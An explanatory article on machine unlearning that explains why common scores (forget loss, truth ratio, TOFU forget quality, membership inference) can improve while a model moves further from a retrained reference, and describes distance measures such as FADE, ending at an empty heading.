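# Why machine unlearning can move a model away from its retrained reference while its scores improve

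## What unlearning is meant to achieve

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work responded to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 17 gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data. If a company has already trained a model on that data, erasing the stored copy does not change the model, so unlearning methods try to remove the data's influence from it. Researchers have since proposed the same techniques for copyrighted books, hazardous knowledge and other material that developers want to remove from large language models.

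A method can do well on the usual tests of unlearning and still move the model away from one retrained without the unwanted data. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied five unlearning methods to a language model and four to an image generator, then compared the results with models that had never seen the unwanted data. Many of the methods improved the scores but left the model further from the comparison model than it had started. In one run, they used a method called ESD to remove Monet's style from the image generator. Afterwards a classifier recognised practically none of the "Monet" pictures as Monet, which is a perfect score, but the distance from the comparison model had grown from 84.4 to 180.9. Two comparison models that differed only in their random seed were 0.27 apart. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*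 (2026) similarly reports that, among image classifiers, the method that came closest to a retrained model's accuracies produced the internal features furthest from that model's on the data to be forgotten.

### The retrained model as the target

The full training data D has two parts. The forget set F is the data whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set R is the rest. Training on all of D gives the original model. Training on R alone, with the same procedure, gives the retrained model, also called the retain-only model, the oracle or the gold standard. An unlearning method changes the original model's weights to produce the unlearned model.

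Training involves chance, such as random initial weights and the order of the batches, so training on R yields a whole distribution of possible models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a match between two such distributions: the unlearned model must be distributed just as a retrained one would be. Approximate unlearning relaxes this. One picks a measure of distance and a tolerance τ, and the two distributions must lie within τ of each other. The measure may compare weights, or it may compare outputs on some set of prompts. A popular version comes from differential privacy and requires, for every set S of possible models,

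Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped.

This standard is justified almost by definition, since data that was never used in training cannot have influenced the weights. Under this standard, successful unlearning does not always mean getting the forget set wrong, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. An ordinary cat photograph in F resembles many cats in R, so the retrained model will probably label it correctly. If somebody had mislabelled the photograph "chair", only a model trained on that example would be likely to repeat the mistake. Feldman's memorization score (2020) measures this difference as the probability that a model predicts an example's label when the example is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not.

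Suppose the two probabilities are 95 and 60 per cent. The example's influence is then 35 points, and unlearning should bring the probability down to 60. A method that drives the probability to zero leaves the model 60 points from the target, though it started only 35 points away. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the same idea in its scoring, that the model should end where retraining would have left it rather than as far as possible from the original.

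Unlearning methods are needed because retraining is expensive. Developers can't find a single training example in a model's weights and cut it out, so the sure method is to remove the example from the dataset and train again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this as often prohibitively expensive for today's models, because retraining from scratch discards all the earlier training. Thousands of people might also request deletions at different times, and a company would have to retrain repeatedly even if it batched the requests. Some schemes keep the exact guarantee of retraining but organise the original training so that a deletion requires redoing only part of it. A developer can't add such a scheme to a model that was trained without one.

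### Three aims under one name

When the goal of unlearning is to delete the influence of particular data, the natural standard is a model retrained without that data. Researchers also use "unlearning" to mean suppressing an output or removing a capability, and the retrained model fits those goals less well or not at all.

Deleting the influence of training data and suppressing a model's outputs are different goals, and achieving one does not necessarily achieve the other. If a company wants its image generator never to draw Spiderman, it could remove every copyrighted Spiderman picture from the training data and retrain, which would delete the influence of those pictures exactly. But Bogen and colleagues point out that the model could still draw him by generalising from the remaining data, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. An output filter might serve the company better,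 but it leaves the generator's weights unchanged and must recognise Spiderman in order to block him, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

Removing a capability raises a different problem because there may be no forget set. WMDP, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a method succeeds on it when the model's accuracy falls. Nobody has specified which training documents gave the model its answers. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the reference would have to be a model trained without any example of the behaviour, including examples missing from the forget set. In practice, nobody may be able to list all of these examples. If the forget set does contain every example, deleting the data and removing the behaviour are the same goal.

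Deleting the influence of training data can require removing a capability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model whose developer trained it on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now remove their influence. If the model had learned from the traces how to solve a broad class of other problems, checking that it no longer answers the questions in that dataset would not show that their influence was gone. Under the retraining standard, the model may keep this wider skill only if a model trained without the traces would have acquired it.

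Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, classifies methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. It suggests that data-protection law may require removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

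Some researchers openly decline to use the retraining standard. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aim to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible. They call this goal "full removal" and distinguish it from "influence removal", though they say the two typically lead to aligned outcomes. Cho and colleagues' measurements give reason to doubt this, at least across everything a model might output.

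### TOFU, a test with a known answer

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one requires doing the retraining. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this practical by using invented data. The language model GPT-4 wrote biographies of 200 fictitious authors from preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions. The dataset has 20 question-answer pairs for each author, or 4,000 in total. Because the authors do not exist, a language model's pretraining data contains nothing about them, and the experimenter controls the only source of the facts.

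In a TOFU experiment, researchers create the original model by finetuning a pretrained model on data about all 200 authors. In the first experiments, five passes over the data raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers then choose a forget set of 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent) and apply an unlearning method, whose computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. Separately, they create the retrained model by finetuning the same pretrained model on the remaining authors alone, without repeating the pretraining. TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned and retrained models on a few prepared answers to each question.

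The set-up represents a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and asks for removal. It is less representative of celebrities, who appear throughout the pretraining data. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared software framework for unlearning experiments, lists TOFU among the three most cited and used benchmarks, along with WMDP and MUSE, a test on news articles and books.

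### Output distributions and KL divergence

A language model does not hold one answer to a question. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far, and the probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product over its tokens:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has probability 0.12. These products get small quickly, so researchers work with the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y|x), which is 2.1 nats here (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The probabilities of all possible answers make up the model's output distribution for x.

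A retrained model's output distribution shows how a model answers when it hasn't learned the information to be forgotten. Cho and colleagues asked a retrained model, which had no training data on the TOFU author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, for the profession of the author's father. Its most likely answer was a professional videographer, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.2, or a probability of about 30 per cent. A respected dermatologist in Taipei came next, at about 15 per cent, followed by others including a massage therapist and a dietitian. These guesses are plausible and fluently written. An unlearned model that matches the retrained one should make about the same guesses with about the same probabilities.

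Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far two distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y)/Q(y)], summed over all answers y.

This quantity is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

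Let r be the retrained model's distribution and p the unlearned model's. KL(r‖p) averages over the retrained model's answers, and it is large when the unlearned model gives some of them almost no probability. KL(p‖r) averages over the unlearned model's answers, and it is large when the unlearned model produces text that the retrained model would hardly ever produce, such as gibberish.

Suppose only two answers exist, videographer and dermatologist, and the retrained model gives each a probability of one half. If an unlearned model gives them 99 and 1 per cent, KL(r‖p) is 1.61 nats and KL(p‖r) is 0.64. If the unlearned model's probability for "dermatologist" then falls to one in a million, KL(p‖r) rises only to 0.69, while KL(r‖p) rises to 6.21. KL(r‖p) grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, because the logarithm contains the retrained model's probability, which is still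 one half, divided by the unlearned model's. KL(p‖r) has no general upper limit either, but it stays small in this example because the retrained model gives both answers a substantial probability.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use KL(r‖p) on the forget set as their "forget distance" in small synthetic experiments, whereas Cho and colleagues add KL(r‖p) and KL(p‖r). Some earlier work tried to maximize the divergence between the unlearned model and the original. Zhang and colleagues found this divergence a poor guide on TOFU, where it grew very large under plain gradient ascent. They conclude that a moderate and stable value is preferable.

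### Four losses

Most unlearning methods for language models finetune the original model to minimize a new loss. Let p now be the model during finetuning and p₀ the original model. Let L(F) and L(R) be the ordinary training loss, the average of −log p(y|x), on the forget set and the retain set.

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign of ordinary training on the forget set:

loss = −L(F).

It pushes the model to make every forget-set answer less likely, and there is no floor at which the loss stops falling.

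Gradient difference (GradDiff, or GD) adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −L(F) + L(R).

Gradient difference trains a model to make the forget-set answers less likely while keeping the retain-set answers likely. In their TOFU experiments, Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set example with one random retain-set example to stay within their compute budget.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from the training of chat assistants, where people mark one of two responses as better. For unlearning, the preferred response w is a refusal such as "I do not know the answer", and the rejected response y is the true answer from the forget set:

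loss = −(1/β) · log σ(β · log[p(w|x)/p₀(w|x)] − β · log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)]), averaged over F.

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and β is a positive constant that the experimenter sets. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the refusal relative to the true answer, compared with the original model. Maini and colleagues found this objective unstable on TOFU, and instead trained the model on a hundred variants of the refusal, together with the retain set.

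Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, drops the preferred response from DPO and keeps only the rejected one:

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + [p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)]^β), averaged over F.

The NPO loss trains the model to make each forget-set answer less likely than it was under the original model, and its push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Unlike the GA loss, it cannot fall below zero. As β approaches zero, the NPO gradient becomes the GA gradient, so β controls how much the two methods differ. Researchers often add the retain-set loss L(R) to NPO and DPO as well.

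None of these formulas includes the retrained model's distribution r. DPO and NPO do refer to another model, but it is the original one, which they use as the starting point to move away from. The formulas understandably leave out r, since a developer who had the retrained model could simply deploy it. The methods rely instead on the idea of reversing training. As Zhang and colleagues explain for gradient ascent, training lowered the loss on the forget set, so raising that loss should roughly undo the training. But none of the four losses has a term that marks when the forget-set answers have become as unlikely as the retrained model would make them.

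## What the usual unlearning scores measure

The direct way to check whether an unlearning method worked is to compare the full output distributions of the unlearned and retrained models. This requires a retrained model and many sampled answers, so most evaluations use proxy scores that need less computation. Researchers calculate some of these, such as forget loss, from the unlearned model alone. Others, such as TOFU's forget quality, require a retrained model but compare it with the unlearned one on a single statistic.

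### Scores that need no retrained model

Forget loss, L(F), is the training loss on the forget set, and a higher value counts as more forgetting. Maini and colleagues report similar information as a probability. They raise the model's probability for an answer to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, then scores 0.9 instead of 0.12, so an answer's length alone does not lower its score. Perplexity, another common measure, is the reciprocal of this score (1.11 here).

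These scores depend only on the probability of the recorded answer, not on which answers replace it. They also improve when unlearning overshoots, that is, when it makes the forget-set answers less likely than the retrained model does.

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that the model gets right. It suits classifiers, where each example has one correct label. For written answers, researchers often use ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest series of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order, then divides the number of words in it by the number in the reference. One TOFU reference answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that repeated this sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, although it got the only fact wrong.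 Dorna and colleagues warn about this weakness.

Two further scores measure recitation. Exact memorization measures how often the model's top prediction for the next token is correct when it is given the true answer up to that point. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of 20, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

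Evaluators usually treat less knowledge as better on all of these scores, although a retrained model would still get some forget-set examples right. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) describes one score for image classifiers that does use a reference model. The "zero-retrain-forgetting" score compares the unlearned model's outputs on the removed data with those of a randomly initialised network. This is an odd reference because the network is untrained, whereas a retrained model has learned from the retain set.

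The usual score for image generators is unlearn accuracy. The benchmark UnlearnCanvas contains pictures of single objects in 50 artistic styles and a separately trained classifier that recognises the styles. To test whether a generator has forgotten Van Gogh, researchers ask it for pictures in his style and count the share that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh. Any other label counts as success, whatever the picture looks like.

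Cho and colleagues prompted retrained generators for styles that were not in their training data. For Van Gogh, the generators produced the same wrong style across different random seeds, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. Pictures from two unlearning methods, EDiff and ESD, looked visibly different, with no particular style or an inconsistent one. Yet unlearn accuracy, which is measured with a classifier, was nearly the same for all of them, at 98 per cent for EDiff, 100 per cent for ESD and 99 per cent for the retrained generators.

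### Membership inference near chance

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to predict whether a particular example was in its training data. The simplest attack uses the loss, because models tend to have lower losses on examples they have trained on. To test unlearning, an evaluator runs the attack on forget-set examples and on similar examples that the model never saw. The result is often reported as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack rates a random forget-set example as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

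*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) includes such attacks in its evaluation but cautions that near-chance results do not by themselves prove that unlearning succeeded. For example, suppose half the forget-set examples have lower losses than every unseen example, and the other half have higher losses than every unseen example. The AUC is exactly 0.5, but anyone who looked for both unusually low and unusually high losses could identify the whole forget set. Overshoot produces such unusually high losses.

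Unlearning scores also depend on which examples are tested. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that most evaluations understate the privacy risk by averaging over randomly chosen examples, many of which the model barely memorized. Their attack targets vulnerable examples one at a time. It uses "shadow models" to learn how a model's outputs for an example differ depending on whether the model unlearned the example or never saw it. Against a method based on gradient ascent, the attack identified at least 20 per cent of the unlearned images on two standard image datasets, while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of unseen ones. For seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, the figure was 54 per cent.

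Naderloui and colleagues also separate privacy from what they call efficacy. Privacy holds if an attacker cannot distinguish forgotten examples from unseen ones. Efficacy concerns whether someone can distinguish the unlearned model's output on an example from a retrained model's, so an evaluator cannot test it by querying the unlearned model alone. The privacy test also requires unseen examples that closely resemble the forget set. Dorna and colleagues note that such examples are hard to construct, which is why the MUSE benchmark adjusts its privacy score using the retrained model's AUC.

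### One statistic from each model

The simplest way to use a retrained model is to subtract its accuracy from the unlearned model's. *Learning with Unlearning* uses the absolute gap in forget accuracy as its main unlearning score. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning in image models, does the same with accuracy and loss. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) measures gaps on the test, retain and forget sets, using perplexity instead of accuracy for text.

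A gap of this kind uses the right target, but two models with the same average accuracy can still disagree on many examples. Two classifiers that each get 60 images out of 100 right may share only 20 of those correct answers, so that only one of them is right on each of the other 80 images. Naderloui and colleagues make this criticism of accuracy comparisons, and *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* adds comparisons of individual examples for the same reason.

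TOFU's forget quality is more elaborate. It starts from the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the true answer and five false answers in the same format. With ã for the paraphrase, â for a false answer and |a| for the number of tokens in an answer, the truth ratio is

R = [average over false answers of P(â|q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|).

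A low ratio means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to false ones, which suggests that it has learned the fact. Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase because finetuning may inflate the probability of the exact wording in the training data. They also wanted to detect models that no longer reproduce an answer but still assign it a higher probability than false ones.

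The term "truth ratio" now covers several formulas. *Replay What Matters* (2026) replaces the ordinary average in the numerator with a geometric mean. Dorna and colleagues divide the true answer's probability by the sum of the true and false answers' probabilities, so a high value means that the model has retained the fact. A high truth ratio may therefore mean opposite things in different papers.

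To get forget quality, researchers compute the truth ratio for every forget-set question in both the unlearned and the retrained model, then compare the two groups of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For each value t, the test compares the share of ratios at or below t in each group. The KS statistic is the largest difference between these shares over all t (*Temper-Then-Tilt*, 2026). The test converts this statistic into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution.

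Maini and colleagues use the p-value as forget quality. Cho and colleagues take its base-10 logarithm, so the best possible score is 0 and the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 becomes −1.3. The test does detect training on the forget set. Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained on 90 per cent of them and obtained a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, or −18.6 on the log scale.

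They sensibly preferred a ratio to raw probabilities because two retrained models that differ only in random seed may assign quite different probabilities to the same answer, though neither has seen the forget set. In Cho and colleagues' results, for example, three retrained models gave the "professional videographer" answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father negative log-likelihoods of 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4. A score that required equal probabilities would count this variation as failure.

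Still, a high p-value only means that the test did not detect a difference, and the test's power depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap between the two collections is 0.3, the p-value is about 0.05 with 40 questions, the size of TOFU's 1 per cent forget set. With the 400 questions of the 10 per cent set, the same gap gives a forget quality of about −15. The test also does not account for which question each ratio came from, so an unlearned model could have the right ratios on the wrong questions and still score perfectly.

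### Five outputs and a matching truth ratio

A small example with invented numbers shows a more serious limitation of a ratio. Suppose a question has only five possible outputs: the true answer, three plausible guesses and a piece of gibberish. Each is one token long, so no correction for length is needed. The true answer stands in for its paraphrase, and the guesses stand in for the false answers.

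| Output | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Guess A | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| Guess B | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.0032 |
| Guess C | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9901 |
| **Truth ratio** | 0.14 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| **Two-way KL from retrained model (nats)** | 2.67 | 0 | 9.02 |

Before unlearning, the average guess has a probability of 0.097 and the true answer 0.70, which gives a truth ratio of 0.14. After unlearning, the ratio is 7.92, exactly the retrained model's value. If this happened for every question, the unlearned and retrained models would have identical sets of truth ratios, and forget quality would be 0, its best value. Yet unlearning has moved the model further from the retrained one, raising the two-way KL divergence between them, KL(r‖p) plus KL(p‖r), from 2.67 to 9.02 nats.

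The unlearned model assigns each of the four sensible answers one hundredth of the probability that the retrained model does. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the truth ratio. The gibberish appears in neither, so raising its probability from 1 to 99 per cent does not change the ratio. Using a geometric mean does not help, because the factor still cancels and the ratio goes from 0.13 to 7.72, again the retrained value.

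The other proxies give mixed results. Forget loss rises from 0.36 to 7.82, compared with 3.22 for the retrained model. Comparing the two models' losses reveals the overshoot, but an evaluator who treats higher loss as better would count it as an improvement. Forget accuracy is zero for both the unlearned and the retrained model, since neither has the true answer as its most likely output.

The truth ratio and the KL divergence would be the same if the fifth output were a fluent refusal instead of gibberish. Anyone who read the outputs would notice gibberish, and Dorna and colleagues include a classifier that detects it, but such a classifier would not flag a fluent refusal.

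### Changing the reference answers

Forget quality can also improve when a model has forgotten too little. Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using the 1 per cent forget set, and forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03. A score below −1.3 still means that the test rejects a match with the retrained model.

In the examples Cho and colleagues show, the unlearned model still recited the answers word for word. When asked about the parents of the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, it replied that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. It gave the paraphrased answers likelihoods similar to the retrained model's, but continued to give the original wording a high likelihood. Maini and colleagues had chosen paraphrases to catch models that suppress the exact wording but keep the fact, whereas this model kept the exact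 wording.

Changing only the reference answers, from paraphrases to the original answers, lowered Cho and colleagues' forget quality score from −5.03 to −31.05. An exact KS test on 40 questions cannot go below about −22.7, so they presumably used a larger sample. The starting score of −20.73 used paraphrases, so it is not directly comparable with −31.05. Forget quality also fell when they made the same switch for the 10 per cent forget set. Adding more reference answers might reduce the problem, though Cho and colleagues doubt that any fixed list could cover all the ways a model might express a fact.

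### Tests of the scores themselves

Several studies have tested which scores are reliable. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small language models on data that included the facts about TOFU's 20 forget-set authors, in varied formats, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. They define a score's faithfulness as the AUC with which it separates the two groups. They then took roughly 400 unlearned models and, for each score, kept the usable ones that it classed as successfully unlearned. They checked whether that classification still held after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, and after relearning, a little further training on the forget set. If an unlearned model recovers the facts much faster than a retrained model learns them, the score probably overstated how much the unlearned model had forgotten.

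The truth ratio was the most faithful of the twelve scores but did poorly under relearning. Extraction strength was the most reliable overall. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had reached the same conclusion about extraction strength in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They checked whether each score's values before and after four kinds of attack were correlated across models. They excluded any score that requires a retrained model, because retraining takes too much compute.

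Two newer studies repeated the exercise. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested 20 scores on text models. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 on a model that takes both images and text. The truth ratio and ROUGE show how much the results vary. In each column, 1 is the best value.

| Study | Truth ratio, faithfulness | Truth ratio, relearning | ROUGE, faithfulness | ROUGE, relearning |
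|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The truth ratio was less faithful on the image-text model than on text models, but more stable under relearning, with an almost perfect result. BLEU, which measures overlapping words, did best overall on the image-text model, while the KS test had the highest faithfulness, at 0.99. Part of the variation may come from the formulas, since Lee and colleagues penalise a score for moving too far in either direction, whereas Dorna and colleagues penalise only signs of returning knowledge. Even so, no ranking of scores seems to hold across kinds of model.

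*The Erasure Illusion* tests whether a score gives consistent results on closely related text. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model further on the forget set and generated fluent rephrasings that this training made more likely, but that were far from the forget set in the model's internal representation. They applied seven common scores to 18 unlearned models, using both the forget set and the rephrasings. In 61.1 per cent of cases the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the rephrasings mostly appeared less thoroughly unlearned.

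This is good evidence that success on the listed examples does not extend to everything a model learned from them. It is weaker evidence about how the unlearned model compares with a retrained one. Jia and colleagues focus on removing knowledge, and they did not compare against a retrained model because doing so would have taken too many resources. A retrained model might also assign fairly high probability to some of the surrogate sentences, having learned similar things from the retain set.

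*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that a model can do well on output-based scores while its internal representations keep recoverable traces of the forget set, and recommends comparing those representations with a retrained model's. Lee and colleagues propose a score that does this. They copy the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model and measure how much worse the original becomes at predicting the forgotten fact. They then divide this by the same measurement for a retrained model's hidden states. The score's faithfulness was 0.97, the highest of their 20 scores. Published results may also be unstable. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, an audit of 263 released image models, found shifts in reported scores that did not come from surviving data.

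However, a high faithfulness figure means only that a score separates models that learned the facts from models that never did. Neither group contains a model that has gone past the retrained one. Before testing robustness, both Dorna and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also drop unlearned models that have lost more than 20 per cent of their general usefulness. A score could therefore do very well in these studies and still fail to detect overshoot. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this about their own score, which they cap at 1, so a model pushed beyond the retrained one gets the same score as a perfect match.

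In two of these studies, methods that overshoot the retrained model score higher than it does. Dorna and colleagues combine four scores into a memorization measure on which higher means less remaining knowledge. The retrained model gets 0.31, NPO 0.52 and gradient difference 0.97. The problem appears only in their separate privacy measure, based on membership inference, where gradient difference gets 0.003 and the retrained model 1.00. Chen and colleagues report an average of many scores that they call forget quality, which is different from TOFU's p-value of the same name. The original model gets 0.687 and the retrained model 0.696, while gradient ascent gets 0.774 and gradient difference 0.781. Gradient ascent also reduced the model's general usefulness to 0.066, compared with 0.444 for the retrained model.

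## How distance from the retrained model is measured

To detect overshoot, an evaluator needs a distance, meaning a number that is smallest when the unlearned model matches the retrained one and grows as the unlearned model deviates in any direction. Researchers compare the models' weights, their internal representations of an input, or their outputs. Unlearning can bring a model closer to the retrained one on one of these measures and take it further away on another, so the claim that a model has moved "further from the retrained model" is incomplete without specifying the distance used.

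### Weights

The simplest distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. It is a poor guide to behaviour. For example, a network might have two hidden units, the first with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second with 5 and 3. Swapping the units leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but the weight distance between the two versions is √26, or about 5.1.

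Nearby weights do not guarantee similar behaviour either. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) looked for smooth paths through weight space, along which the losses never suddenly worsen, between pairs of unlearned models. One path connected two models that had unlearned news articles with a method called RMU. Along it, the scores for memorised text and for knowledge stayed nearly level, while a privacy leakage score, for which 0 is ideal, swung between −100 and +100. They conclude that models close together in weight space can leak very different amounts of information. But a smooth path can be long, so this is better evidence that the models are connected than that they are close.

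They also interpolated the weights in a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. For much of the way the model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain stretches, so forgetting is not proportional to weight distance. On straight lines between retrained and unlearned models, the forgetting scores changed smoothly only for NPO.

A model can also behave like the retrained one while its weights stay close to the original's. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) briefly finetuned original image classifiers on a retrained model's outputs, using less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining. The classifiers then made much the same predictions as retrained ones. Most evaluations compare outputs rather than weights for reasons like this, and because comparing distributions over millions of weights is impractical.

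### FADE

The distances that Cho and colleagues reported for the Monet generator come from their measure FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). It estimates the two-way KL divergence between the retrained model's distribution r and the unlearned model's distribution p. Nobody can list every possible answer to a question, so they work from samples:

1. Sample 100 answers to the question from the retrained model.
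2. Compute each answer's log-probability under both models.
3. Subtract the unlearned model's figure from the retrained model's and average over the 100 answers. This estimates KL(r‖p).
4. Sample 100 answers from the unlearned model and repeat with the roles swapped. This estimates KL(p‖r).
5. Take the absolute value of each average and add the two.

Cho and colleagues draw every token from the model's full distribution. Common shortcuts, such as choosing only among the few most likely tokens, would change the distribution they are trying to measure.

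The first term can be roughly calculated from their published figures for the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The figures cover ten answers that together make up about 72 per cent of one retrained model's probability. The table shows the average of the log-ratios over those ten answers, weighted by that model's probabilities.

| Model compared with the first retrained model | Average log-ratio (nats) |
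|---|---|
| Second retrained model | 1.0 |
| Third retrained model | 3.4 |
| DPO | 15 |
| NPO | 24 |
| Gradient ascent | 1,890 |

### The seed baseline

The second and third models in the table have never seen any data about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, yet they are 1.0 and 3.4 nats from the first. An unlearned model at a distance of 3 would be about as close to the first as another retrained model is. Without the first two rows, a reader might think a distance of 3 was a failure, or that 15 was almost a success.

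Cho and colleagues therefore retrain the model three times with different random seeds and compute FADE between the results. This seed baseline varies by task. For their image generators, it was 0.27 for Monet, 1.0 for Picasso and 1.9 for Van Gogh. A distance of 1.5 would be within the baseline for Van Gogh but more than five times the baseline for Monet.

Cho and colleagues call the baseline the minimum achievable distance, which is slightly too strong. If retrained models scatter randomly around a centre, a model at the centre is closer to them, on average, than they are to one another. With ordinary squared distance, the average is half as large. Three seeds also give only three pairs, too few to show how much the baseline varies.

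### Where FADE can mislead

The last row of the table comes from answers that gradient ascent had made nearly impossible. The retrained model's most likely answer, "a professional videographer", had a negative log-likelihood of 25.1 under NPO, which is a probability of about one in 80 billion, and 1,856 under gradient ascent. Nobody using the two unlearned models would notice that difference, but gradient ascent's distance is nearly 80 times NPO's. A few such answers can outweigh all the others in an average over many questions.

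Because of this sensitivity, an unlearned model can appear further from the retrained model in KL divergence but closer in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier example with five possible outputs, the original model was 0.66 from the retrained one in total variation and 2.67 nats away in two-way KL divergence. Suppose an unlearned model copies the retrained model's probabilities, except that it reduces guess C from 0.23 to e⁻⁵⁰ and gives the difference to guess A. Total variation falls to 0.23, while KL divergence rises to 11.3. Both measures rise when the model collapses into gibberish, as in the original version of the example, where total variation reaches 0.98. A larger FADE value is therefore most convincing when the model's typical outputs have also visibly changed.

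Estimating the distance from sampled answers adds error when rare answers matter. If the retrained model gives some answer once in 200 tries, a sample of 100 misses it 61 per cent of the time. With a log-ratio of 1,800, that answer adds 9 nats to the true average, but it adds either nothing or at least 18 nats to the estimate. Cho and colleagues found little variation between runs except when a model had moved far from the retrained one, which is where one would expect this problem. Answer length also affects the distance, because log-ratios add up over tokens. If two models differ by 1 nat per token on average, the difference is 20 nats for a 20-token answer and 200 nats for a 200-token answer.

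The absolute values cause a smaller distortion. A true KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate can be, particularly for images, and Cho and colleagues use absolute values to keep errors from canceling. If both true averages were close to 0 and each estimate had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the reported distance would average about 1.6. This matters near the seed baseline but hardly at all for distances in the hundreds. A strongly negative average would be more worrying because it would mean the approximation had failed, but after step 5 it looks like a large distance.

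Images require a further approximation. The generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, and calculating the exact probability of an image under such a model takes too much computation. Cho and colleagues instead add known noise to the image at 100 evenly spaced steps and have both models predict that noise. They treat the image as more likely under the model that predicts the noise more accurately, and they replace the log-ratio with a weighted sum of the differences in squared error.

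This requires two assumptions. The first is that the gap between the denoising loss, which only bounds the image's log-probability, and the true value is similar for both models. The second is that a term for the last denoising step, which the loss leaves out, is nearly the same for both. Cho and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the models have the same architecture and mostly the same training data. Their argument works well for two retrained models, which supply the seed baseline. It is weaker for an unlearned model, because its final round of training had a different objective, and nobody has checked how much this difference contributes to the measured distance.

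### Comparing many models at once

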